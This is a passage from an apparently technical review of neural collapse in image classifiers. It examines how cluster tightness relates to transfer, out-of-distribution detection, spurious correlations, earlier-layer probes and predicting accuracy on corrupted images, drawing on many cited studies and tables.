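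Harun and colleagues use an energy score instead of measuring distance directly. The score is high when the classifier gives at least one class a high score. Under neural collapse, the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, so an image gets a high score only if its representation points towards one of those means. *Unpacking Softmax* cites earlier work that also links collapse to the average representation of unfamiliar images being at right angles to all the class means. An image whose representation is at right angles to every weight vector scores about zero for every class, apart from the bias, so it is easy to flag.

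Masarczyk and colleagues found that their compressed networks came closer to this right-angle condition and detected unfamiliar images better. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The chance that the detector rated a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one rose from 64% to 77%. The same kind of training had reduced transfer from the last layer, so the trade-off between detection and transfer also appears without a projector or an entropy penalty.

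Tight clusters help only if unfamiliar images land outside them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes how this can fail when all the training images come from one visual domain. The features that distinguish that domain from others are then the same for every class, so they don't help the network tell the classes apart, and training can compress them away. A network trained only on chest X-rays, for example, can separate its classes without representing the difference between an X-ray and a photograph of a dog, so the dog may land inside one of the clusters. The paper treats neural collapse as the extreme case, in which the representation varies only in the directions that separate the classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 cover many visual domains, so experiments on them would tend to miss this problem.

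### Which change improved transfer?

Harun and colleagues compare their full method with ordinary networks that have neither the penalty nor the projector. For VGG17, the full method improved transfer and raised NC1 from 0.766 to 2.175 in the encoder layer that the probes used. Their table is easy to misread because it lists the full method's projector NC1, 0.393, next to its encoder's new-class error. NC1 therefore seems to fall as transfer improves, which would contradict the paper's argument. The table below uses the encoder's values throughout.

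| Network | NC1, ordinary | NC1, full method | New-class error, ordinary | New-class error, full method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766 | 2.175 | 49.54% | 41.85% | 7.69 |
| ResNet18 | 1.110 | 1.762 | 49.42% | 47.72% | 1.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.467 | 5.769 | 52.68% | 52.63% | 0.05 |

The clusters loosened in all three networks, but only VGG17 transferred much better. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the clusters loosened enough to more than double NC1, yet new-class error stayed the same. This suggests that looser source clusters alone are not enough to improve transfer.

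In the VGG17 experiments, Harun and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time, which allows a closer check. The rows below run from the encoder with the tightest clusters to the one with the loosest.

| VGG17 network | Encoder NC1 | New-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.54% |
| Full method, no entropy penalty | 1.308 | 44.56% |
| Full method, batch normalization | 1.401 | 51.96% |
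| Full method, one-layer projector | 1.673 | 45.37% |
| Full method | 2.175 | 41.85% |
| Full method, squared error as the loss | 2.267 | 59.56% |
| Full method, wider projector | 2.341 | 43.33% |
| Full method, entropy penalty doubled | 2.861 | 42.62% |
| Full method, classifier frozen in the symmetric arrangement | 3.794 | 57.42% |
| Full method, trainable projector | 13.953 | 39.38% |

The loosest encoder had the lowest error, but over all ten networks the rank correlation between NC1 and error is only about −0.30. Without the two networks that have a different loss or a frozen classifier, it is about −0.81. Encoder NC1 therefore predicts error fairly well among networks with the same loss and a trainable classifier, but poorly when either of those changes.

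Normalization seems to have mattered more than the entropy penalty. Switching from batch to group normalization raised NC1 by 0.77 and lowered the error by 10.11 points, which is more than the full method's advantage over the ordinary VGG17. Adding the penalty raised NC1 by slightly more, 0.87, but lowered the error by only 2.71 points. If the error depended mainly on NC1, the two changes should have lowered it by similar amounts. Group normalization probably also helps in some other way, and the original argument for it was about batch statistics, not clusters.

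The network with batch normalization is also a counterexample to the claim that looser clusters transfer better. Its clusters were looser than the ordinary network's, 1.401 against 0.766, but it transferred 2.42 points worse. If the ordinary network also used batch normalization, as seems likely, then the penalty and the projector together made transfer worse until the normalization was changed. This might also help explain ViT-Tiny's result, since vision transformers normally have no batch normalization to replace. But ResNet18's batch normalization was replaced, and its gain was still small.

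Squared error is the clearest case of nearly equal clustering with unequal transfer. The VGG17 encoder trained with it had almost the same NC1 as the one trained with cross-entropy, but its error on new classes was 17.71 points higher. Kornblith and colleagues found that squared error produced the tightest clusters of all nine losses and by far the worst probe results, which seemed to support the clustering explanation. The VGG17 result suggests that squared error also harms transfer in a way that doesn't depend on source clustering.

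The projector's figures do not follow the predicted pattern either. As the penalty's multiplier went from 0 to 0.05 to 0.1, NC1 in the projector rose from 0.260 to 0.393 to 0.428. New-class error measured at the projector also rose, from 61.99% to 66.36% to 67.88%, although it was predicted to fall.

Tightness alone does not explain detection either. A one-layer projector had slightly tighter clusters than the standard two-layer version (0.375 against 0.393), but its detection error was much higher (87.37% against 65.10%). Across the ten VGG17 projectors that Harun and colleagues report, the rank correlation between NC1 and detection error is about 0.07. The trade-off between the encoder and the projector is large, but within one kind of layer NC1 barely predicts which network detects better.

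The tables give a single figure for each configuration and no spread across training runs, so differences of a point or less, such as the one between the standard and the doubled penalty, may be noise. The gaps of 10 and 17 points are almost certainly too large to be noise.

In a smaller experiment that comes closest to changing only one variable, Harun and colleagues trained a VGG17 without a projector on only ten ImageNet classes and varied the penalty's multiplier from 0 to 1. As the multiplier rose, error on new classes fell steadily from 77.78% to 64.96%, while error on the ten training classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. The penalty therefore improves transfer, at least for a network trained on few classes. But the penalty loosens the clusters and also spreads the representations over more dimensions, and either change could explain the improvement. They report that the effective number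 of dimensions rose with the multiplier. Testing a penalty that loosened each class only within the dimensions already in use would help separate the two effects.

### Tighter clusters with better transfer

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct contrary evidence in *Neural Collapse by Design*. They tried to make networks collapse more completely because they believed this improves transfer. Their losses scale both the representations and the classifier's weight vectors to length 1, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the vectors' directions. The most successful loss, NONL, falls when an example's representation points the same way as its own class's weight vector and rises when representations from other classes point that way.

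The table compares five training methods, using linear probes on eight datasets. It also shows how far apart examples of the same class lay in networks trained on CIFAR-100. Lower values mean tighter clusters.

| Training | Distance within classes (CIFAR-100) | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.05 | 67.0 |
| Frozen symmetric classifier (ETF + DR) | 0.61 | 54.6 |
| NormFace | 0.06 | 68.7 |
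| NTCE | 0.05 | 68.3 |
| NONL | 0.06 | 70.7 |

The three losses with the tightest clusters all transferred better than cross-entropy, and NONL transferred best on seven of the eight datasets, so tighter source clusters do not always harm transfer. They do not always help either, because freezing the classifier tightened the clusters and lowered transfer by 12.4 points. Harun and colleagues also found that a frozen classifier gave poor transfer, although in their case the encoder's clusters were looser. Freezing the classifier seems to harm transfer whether the clusters become tighter or looser.

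Koromilas and colleagues don't report collapse for the networks used in the transfer tests. They report it only for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the transfer tests use both as target datasets, so the networks in those tests must have trained on something else. NONL probably tightened the clusters in those networks too, but the table doesn't show by how much.

The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Kornblith and colleagues. NormFace is almost the same loss as cosine softmax, differing by a bias term. Yet replacing cross-entropy with cosine softmax lowered probe accuracy on car models from 60.3% to 36.7%, while replacing it with NormFace raised accuracy from 25.9% to 29.7%. The cross-entropy baselines are so different that the pretraining or the probes must have differed greatly.

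Temperature could account for some of the disagreement. Cosine softmax reached 62.9% on cars at a temperature of 0.01, better than cross-entropy, but only 25.7% at 0.08. The same loss can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on its temperature, so comparing losses at one temperature each reveals little about whether collapse itself helps.

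## Spurious correlations and earlier layers

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network learns to tell the animals apart by shape, and another by background. Both map the cows to one tight cluster and the camels to another, with the same spread and the same distance between the centres. On new photographs of cows in the desert and camels in a meadow, the shape network is 100% accurate and the background network is 0% accurate.

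Nobody could have predicted this from the training representations, because the two networks have the same CDNV, the same NC1 and the same value of any other marker computed from those representations and their labels. Held-out images from the same source don't help, because the cows in them also stand on grass.

A measure that also depends on the inputs, such as geometric complexity, might differ between the two networks, but it still couldn't predict which one will do better. The same pictures with the same two labels could also be used to train a classifier of meadows and deserts. On that task, the background network would score 100% after the swap and the shape network 0%. The networks and the training data are the same for both tasks, so any marker that ranks one network above the other is wrong for one of them.

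The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means.

### Exceptions to the pattern

The example depends on a perfect correlation, and real correlations usually have exceptions. Suppose that 5% of the cows stand on sand and 5% of the camels on grass, and that the background network places grass at +5 and sand at −5 along a line. The average cow is then at 4.5 and the average camel at −4.5. Each class has a variance of 4.75, so the CDNV is 4.75/81, or about 0.06. A shape network that places every cow at +5 and every camel at −5 has a CDNV of zero, so in this case the better network does have the tighter clusters.

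There is some evidence of this trace in trained networks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, observe that networks trained on biased data form a "biased, non-collapsed feature space" early in training, which is hard to reverse. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives an example with coloured digits. For the first two epochs, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour, and the output alone could separate the typical examples from the exceptions.

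The trace may fade during training, because a network can memorize individual exceptions and move them into the right cluster without learning anything about shape. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a larger gap between training and test accuracy for the exceptions than for typical examples, as one would expect if the network had memorized them.

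Other measures work better but require more labels. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), networks had lower worst-group accuracy when representations of the same class were less well aligned and depended more on the spurious attribute. A group is a combination of class and attribute, such as cows on sand, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. To measure how much a representation depends on the background, someone has to suspect that the background matters and label it.

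### What the last layer still contains

A network that fails on swapped backgrounds may still represent shape. Suppose the last layer contains two numbers, one for shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for background (+3 for grass, −3 for sand). If all the training cows are on grass and all the training camels are on sand, the cows are at (1, 3) and the camels are at (−1, −3), which is complete collapse. A cow on sand is at (1, −3), which is 6 units from the cow centre and only 2 from the camel centre, so the nearest-centre rule labels it a camel. A classifier that ignored the background number would label it a cow.

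In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that real networks are often like this. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds placed on land and water backgrounds. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. Kirichenko and colleagues varied this share, trained a ResNet-50 on each version, and tested each network on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

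| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognized the birds about equally well with the background removed. They had learned the relevant features, but the background had overridden them.

These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. The label followed the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images where they disagreed. But a new linear classifier, fitted to the same representations with balanced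 data, identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes. When it showed cars and trucks, this worked only if the halves disagreed in some of the network's training images, though 1% was enough.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, is to discard the network's classifier and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. They tested it on two image datasets and two text datasets:

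| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

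Retraining only the classifier keeps every layer below it frozen, so the clusters don't change. On CelebA, the same representations can give a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% or 88.3% depending on the classifier, so clustering in the final layer can't explain the difference.

Later work reported that retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the training set, and neural collapse seemed a possible reason. If typical examples dominate the class means, a classifier aligned with those means will inherit their bias. Held-out examples have not collapsed, so a classifier fitted to them might be fairer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested this explanation and rejected it. On the four datasets in the table, NC1 did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Retraining helped mainly when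 groups were better balanced in the new data than in the original data, and some methods that seemed to work without group labels had indirectly improved that balance.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

If a new classifier on the last layer helps this much, one on an earlier layer might help more. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze publicly available networks and fitted a linear classifier to the representation at each layer. They compared the best earlier layer with the last one in a few-shot setting, where they fitted the classifiers to labelled examples of the shifted data, and a zero-shot setting, where they fitted them to the original training data.

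The name "zero-shot" is not quite accurate, since they still used labelled shifted data to choose the best layer. For the ImageNet variants, they chose it on the test images themselves, which favours the earlier layers because the best of several candidates will look good partly by luck.

The table gives the zero-shot gains. For the three datasets where the proportions of groups change, accuracy means worst-group accuracy.

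| What changes | Dataset | Gain over the last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The link between colour and label | Coloured MNIST | 7 |
| The proportions of the groups | Waterbirds | 7.7 (79.4% to 87.1%) |
| | CelebA | 26.0 (56.0% to 82.0%) |
| | MultiCelebA (several spurious attributes) | 25.2 (20.8% to 46.0%) |
| Noise and other corruptions | CIFAR-10-C | 2 to 5, depending on the network |
| | CIFAR-100-C | 1 to 3 |
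| The style of the images | ImageNet silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture | 2 |
| | ImageNet-A | 0.9 |
| | ImageNet-R | 0.3 |

The large gains all come from datasets with rare groups. The gains for changes of style are small enough that choosing the layer on the test set could explain much of them.

In the few-shot setting, the advantage of earlier layers depended on how much shifted data was available. With 3% or less of the shifted data, earlier layers gained 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. With all of the data, the gain shrank to 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, although a ResNet on coloured MNIST still gained 16.8. In Uselis and Oh's comparisons using all the data, the change for vision transformers ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points across three datasets.

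On Waterbirds, the last layer and the layer below it performed almost equally well in the few-shot setting (93.9% and 94.0%), but the last layer did worse in the zero-shot setting (79.4% and 86.7%). The last layer therefore seems to have kept the information needed to classify the birds, but a classifier fitted to biased data relies more on the background when it uses that layer. On coloured MNIST, the gap remained even with plenty of balanced data, so the last layer had probably lost some useful information there.

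To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how sensitive each layer is to the shift. They took the training and test images of one group, such as blond men in CelebA, and computed two averages. D(train, test) is the mean squared distance between a training image's representation and a test image's, and D(train, train) is the same for pairs of training images. The score is

sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|

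The score is zero when test images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. If those average distances are 3 and 2, the score is 0.5. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the rare groups had much higher scores in the last layer than in earlier ones, while the common groups had lower scores. Uselis and Oh conclude that earlier layers are more stable under distribution shift.

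Memorization may be a better explanation. In CelebA, the shift lies in how much each group counts, and blond men in the test set should look much like blond men in the training set. The mean squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of their variances plus the squared distance between their centres, so

sensitivity = |1 − (Var_train + Var_test + ‖μ_train − μ_test‖²) / (2 Var_train)|

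If the training images have a variance of 1 and the test images a variance of 4 around the same centre, the score is 1.5 without any shift. Hui and colleagues found this kind of difference between training and test clusters in ordinary image classifiers, and here it seems to be worst for the rare groups. Uselis and Oh suggest that memorizing rare examples may make the last layer too specialized. If so, researchers could detect the problem before any shift occurs by testing held-out images from the training distribution, provided the groups were labelled.

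### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed a general reason why earlier layers can transfer better. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small images, then fitted a linear probe to every layer. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on the seventh of 19 layers reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

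Much of the clustering happens in the layers of the tunnel, which add little accuracy. Across these layers, each class contracts towards its centre, the centres move apart, and the representation shrinks to about as many dimensions as there are classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to classify ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell after it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy began to fall at an earlier layer. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

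So within one network, tighter clusters went with worse transfer. But depth or the number of dimensions in use could have caused the worse transfer. The same is true of the encoder and projector that Harun and colleagues later built.

In an earlier paper from that group, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether all networks have tunnels. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. To measure the strength of a tunnel, they computed the share of out-of-distribution accuracy that survives to the last hidden layer:

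retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If the best layer reaches 60% and the last one 45%, the network retains 75% of its best layer's performance. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average across eight target datasets, which Harun and colleagues class as a strong tunnel. Another 21 had medium or weak tunnels, and four had essentially none. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, but among eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak.

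Several features of the training and architecture made a difference. The table shows three of the paired comparisons, in which the other settings stayed the same.

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Removing pooling from the first two stages of a VGG (32 × 32 images) | 64.9% | 84.4% |

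The number of training classes mattered most in a statistical model of all the results. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images per class had much less effect. Galanti and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on more classes had better few-shot accuracy.

The paper also recommends high-resolution images, but the evidence for this is weaker. Raising the resolution from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels made no detectable difference to retained accuracy, and raising it to 224 × 224 had a small effect by the paper's own scale. Resolution had a large effect only on the product of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, which also rises when the network improves overall.

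Harun and colleagues revise the hypothesis to say that the tunnel gets shorter as the training data become more diverse, and disappears if the data are diverse enough. This would explain why late layers look worse in CIFAR results than in the networks people normally use.

Probes on the training classes are a poor guide to where the tunnel begins. In one 17-layer VGG, the in-distribution probe first reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. Cutting the network at layer 14 would therefore have kept about five layers too many for transfer.

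### No layer is best for every network

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, compared layers across six architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five unseen classes. They did this with photographs from CIFAR-100, where the unseen classes were five kinds of flower, and with Chinese calligraphy, where the classes were the artists.

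A standard vision transformer separated the unseen classes best in its early layers, less than a third of the way through. A Swin transformer, which works on patches of increasing size, separated them best at its final stage. Each network's best layer was usually the same for flowers and calligraphy, so which layer is best seems to depend more on the architecture than on the data. In a companion study, *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification* (2024), most networks had their best layer in the middle.

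Dyballa and colleagues also report how well the classes clustered. They used k-means to group the representations from each network's best layer, then scored how well the groups matched the true classes, from 0 to 1. The figures below are for CIFAR-100.

| Network | Accuracy, seen classes | Clustering, seen classes | Clustering, unseen classes | Probe accuracy, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
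| ViT | 97% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 90% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 80% |
| CvT | 95% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Pyramid ViT | 92% | 0.76 | 0.21 | 82% |
| PoolFormer | 93% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 83% |
| Swin | 95% | 0.71 | 0.04 | 67% |

The networks with the best and worst clusters on the seen classes were also best and worst on the unseen ones. Among the four in between, better clustering of the seen classes was associated with slightly worse results on the unseen ones. With six networks and five kinds of flower, neither pattern is strong evidence. In the table, though, accuracy on the seen classes was a poor guide to results on the unseen ones. Swin matched two other networks on the seen classes but scored 13 points lower than they did on the flowers.

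The probe scores are also much higher than the clustering scores. In Swin, the flowers hardly clustered, yet a linear classifier trained on labelled examples got two thirds of them right, compared with 20% from guessing.

### Clusters that hold across environments

The experiments with earlier layers make collapse look like something to avoid. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead try to use it against spurious correlations. They divide the training data into environments, which are subsets with different links between background and label, and train the network to form the same collapsed structure in all of them. The method has four steps:

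1. A learned mask splits each image into a part that should show the object and a part that should show the background.
2. If nobody has labelled the environments, a separate model for each environment learns to predict the class from the background part. Each image then moves to the environment whose model gives its true class the highest score, and the process repeats until few images move.
3. The classifier's weights stay fixed in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. The mask learns to keep whatever lets images of a class line up with the same weight vector in every environment.
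4. A final network trains on the masked images.

The table compares the method, with labelled environments, to ordinary training and 16 other methods for out-of-distribution generalization. The last column gives the better of two alternatives that also learn a mask but with a different training rule.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 16 other methods | Chen and colleagues | Best other mask |
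|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 64.4% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 45.4% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Objects on photographed scenes | 20.1% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in natural settings) | 73.6% | 78.2% | 85.4% | not reported |

The method beat all 16 on every dataset, by 6 to 7 points. But another mask came within about 2 points on the three datasets where the two were compared, so most of the gain seems to come from the mask rather than the collapsed structure. Applying the mask to the network's features instead of the pixels made a larger difference, raising accuracy on the photographed scenes to 43.7% but lowering it on coloured MNIST to 58.7%. Chen and colleagues also used a tenth of the test environment to select the best model, so the method isn't a forecast from training data alone.

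Still, the idea behind it is sound, because checking whether clusters agree across environments provides information that clusters from one environment can't. The background network puts grass at +5 and sand at −5. If 90% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 80% in another, the average cow is at 4 in the first and 3 in the second, even though the network treats each background the same way in both. In a shape network, the average cow stays at 5. The shift in the average is a warning that the network relies on something unstable, and it is visible before any test data exist. If only 10% of the cows in the test data stand on grass, the average cow moves to −4, on the camels' side.

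Coloured MNIST has a similar structure, with correlations between colour and label of 0.9 and 0.8 in the two training environments and 0.1 in the test data. Chen and colleagues measure the movement by computing the class means separately in each environment and measuring how far they are from the ideal symmetric arrangement. When they compared their method with ordinary training and one other method, class means closer to that arrangement went with higher accuracy on the shifted data.

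*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes the same failure after deployment. When the inputs change, their representations drift away from the weight vector of the correct class, and the paper's method is designed to realign the two while the network is in use.

Comparing environments helps only if they differ in the feature that later changes. If every cow in both environments stands on grass, the background network's cluster centres don't move between them. This kind of marker therefore needs training data from varied sources, along with labels or a good guess about which examples belong together.

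## Corrupted images

Someone with only a trained network and a batch of new, unlabelled photographs, perhaps from a camera with a dirty lens, can't compare environments but may still want to know how accurate the network will be on the new data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this task OOD performance prediction in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It is easier than forecasting from training data alone because the shifted images are available.

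Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested whether clusters in the final layer can supply the estimate. They kept the network fixed and varied the test set. (Choosing between networks is a separate problem, and there accuracy on ordinary images is the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones.)

### Estimating accuracy without labels

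Their main test data came from CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity each. That makes 95 test sets of 10,000 images. CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C apply the same idea to other datasets. For each test set, the procedure is:

1. Run the images through the network and record each image's final-layer representation and predicted class.
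2. Group the images by predicted class and compute a score from the groups.
3. Turn the score into an estimated error rate, using a straight line fitted to other shifted test sets whose labels are known.

Fitting the line takes labels, so the method saves labelling only for the new test set.

Xie and colleagues judged each score by its R², the share of the variation in error across test sets that a straight line accounts for. An R² of 1 means all the test sets lie exactly on the line.

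### Dispersion and compactness

Suppose a test set has n images and the network has C classes. Write nⱼ for the number of images that the network assigns to class j, μⱼ for the mean representation of those images, and μ for the mean of all the images. The two scores are

dispersion = log( Σⱼ nⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (C − 1) )

compactness = −log( Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − μ₍ᵢ₎‖² / (n − C) )

where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the group that contains image i. Dispersion is high when the groups lie far apart, and compactness is high when images lie close to the centre of their own group.

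Unlike CDNV, which is a ratio, both scores depend on scale. Doubling every representation adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the dispersion. This matters little with a single network, whose weights stay the same for every test set, but it makes scores from different networks hard to compare. Dispersion also grows by log 2 each time the number of images doubles, so the comparison requires test sets of equal size.

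Xie and colleagues justify dispersion with an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier. For two classes that make up shares P₁ and P₂ of the data,

error ≤ 2P₁P₂ / (1 + P₁P₂Δ)

where Δ is a distance between the classes. As Δ grows, the limit falls. But one of the distances they suggest for Δ, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the gap between classes relative to the spread within them. The theory therefore supports a ratio of gap to spread, and gives no reason to expect the gap alone to be enough. It also concerns the best classifier for the shifted data, whereas the network keeps the classifier it already has.

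### What the scores predicted

Dispersion worked very well on corrupted images. The table gives R² for dispersion and three other methods, averaged over three networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wider ResNet50).

| Method | What it measures | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Distance between predicted groups | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| ProjNorm | Change in the weights after fine-tuning on the test images | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
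| Average confidence | Highest output probability for each image | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| Fréchet distance | Distance between training and test representations | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |

ProjNorm was slightly better than dispersion on two of the three datasets, but it has to retrain the network for every test set. On CIFAR-10-C it took 326 seconds per test set on average, compared with 11 seconds for dispersion.

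The figures are high partly because of the test data. Each corruption comes in five severities, and both accuracy and the quality of the representations tend to fall as severity rises. Almost any quantity that tracks severity will therefore predict accuracy fairly well, as average confidence does on two of the datasets.

Dispersion also predicted well on CIFAR-10-C test sets in which a few classes supplied most of the images, with an average R² of 0.953, against 0.873 for ProjNorm. Without the weights nⱼ, a few rare groups with badly estimated centres can dominate the score. For ResNet50, removing the weights lowered R² from 0.968 to 0.748. Dispersion also remained a good predictor with only 50 images per test set.

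Compactness, by contrast, was largely unrelated to error. Xie and colleagues call this surprising. They had expected both scores to predict error, since good representations are supposed to have distant classes and tight clusters. Their published evidence is a single scatter plot for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10-C, so it's unclear how far the finding extends to other networks and datasets.

The usual alternative to both scores is to measure how far the new data lie from the training data, assuming that a larger shift lowers accuracy more. Xie and colleagues found pairs of test sets where this fails badly. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10-C, two test sets had nearly equal Fréchet distances from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. With a different distance measure, accuracy was 66.53% at a distance of 87.63 and 47.73% at 88.35.

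These pairs are hand-picked, and Fréchet distance still has an R² of 0.858 for this network. But distance can mislead because a corruption may move every representation a long way without changing any predictions, if the classifier gives no weight to the direction of the move. A much smaller move across a decision boundary can change many predictions.

### Why tighter groups can have more errors

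Grouping images by predicted class can make the clusters look tighter as accuracy falls. In a made-up example, suppose the representation is a single number. Dogs follow a bell curve centered at +4 and an equal number of cats follow one centered at −4, both with a variance of 1. The network predicts "dog" for any positive number and misclassifies only 0.003% of images.

If a corruption pulls the centres in to +1 and −1 without changing the variance of either class, the error rate rises to 15.9%. The predicted dogs now exclude the dogs that fell below zero and include the cats that rose above it. Because this group is cut off at zero, its variance is only about 0.64, lower than that of the full bell curve of dogs.

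| True class centres | Error | Variance within true classes | Variance within predicted groups | Squared distance of predicted groups from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 0.003% | 1 | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| ±2 | 2.3% | 1 | 0.93 | 4.07 |
| ±1 | 15.9% | 1 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Both at 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Compactness rises from the first row to the third, which should be a good sign, but dispersion drops sharply. In the last row, the two classes coincide, so the network can do no better than chance, yet the predicted groups are the most compact in the table.

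In a real network, a corruption such as noise may also spread the representations out, which would lower compactness. If the two effects roughly cancel, compactness would show little relation to error, as Xie and colleagues found. Another possible explanation is that, as in the table, the variance within the true classes stays the same, so compactness would not predict accuracy even with perfect labels. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring compactness with true labels, but Xie and colleagues report true-label results only for dispersion.

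One centre per class may also describe the effects of corruption poorly. *HOLE* (2025) looks at connected clumps of representations in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C. Under the strongest noise, the number of clumps at layer 11 rose from 33 to 128, but each clump still contained mostly one class. Average distance to a single centre describes this kind of splitting badly.

### When the predicted labels are wrong

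Dispersion also depends on predicted labels, but errors in those labels did not make it less predictive on corrupted images. The average R² on CIFAR-10-C was 0.970 with true labels and 0.972 with predicted labels, and true labels also did slightly worse on the other two datasets.

Predicted labels can even be an advantage. In the example with cats and dogs, suppose a corruption adds 10 to every representation, moving the centres to 6 and 14. The network now classifies every image as a dog and is wrong half the time. Grouping the images by predicted label gives a single group centred on the overall mean, so the distance used in the dispersion score falls to zero, whereas grouping them by true label leaves the distance between the classes unchanged.

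Adversarial images, by contrast, are altered to fool the network, and Xie and colleagues found that these alterations push the predicted groups farther apart. If an attack moved every dog image to the cat centre and every cat image to the dog centre, dispersion would not change, but accuracy would fall to nearly zero.

They fitted a line to CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict error on adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Dispersion had a mean squared error of 1.359, worse than the four other methods they tried, which ranged from 0.847 to 0.933. A version of dispersion that used true labels and normalized representations reached 0.483, though the normalization may explain part of that improvement.

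They also tried replacing the predicted labels with groups found by k-means, so that the score could be used on a network without a classifier. This gave weaker predictions, and the gap grew with the number of classes. K-means searches for groups with the least spread within them. These are also the groups with the highest dispersion, because the spread within groups and the spread between them add up to a fixed total, the squared distance of all the images from the overall mean. This may explain the weaker predictions, since the groups it finds may be well separated but have little to do with the classes, such as light and dark pictures.

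### Natural shifts

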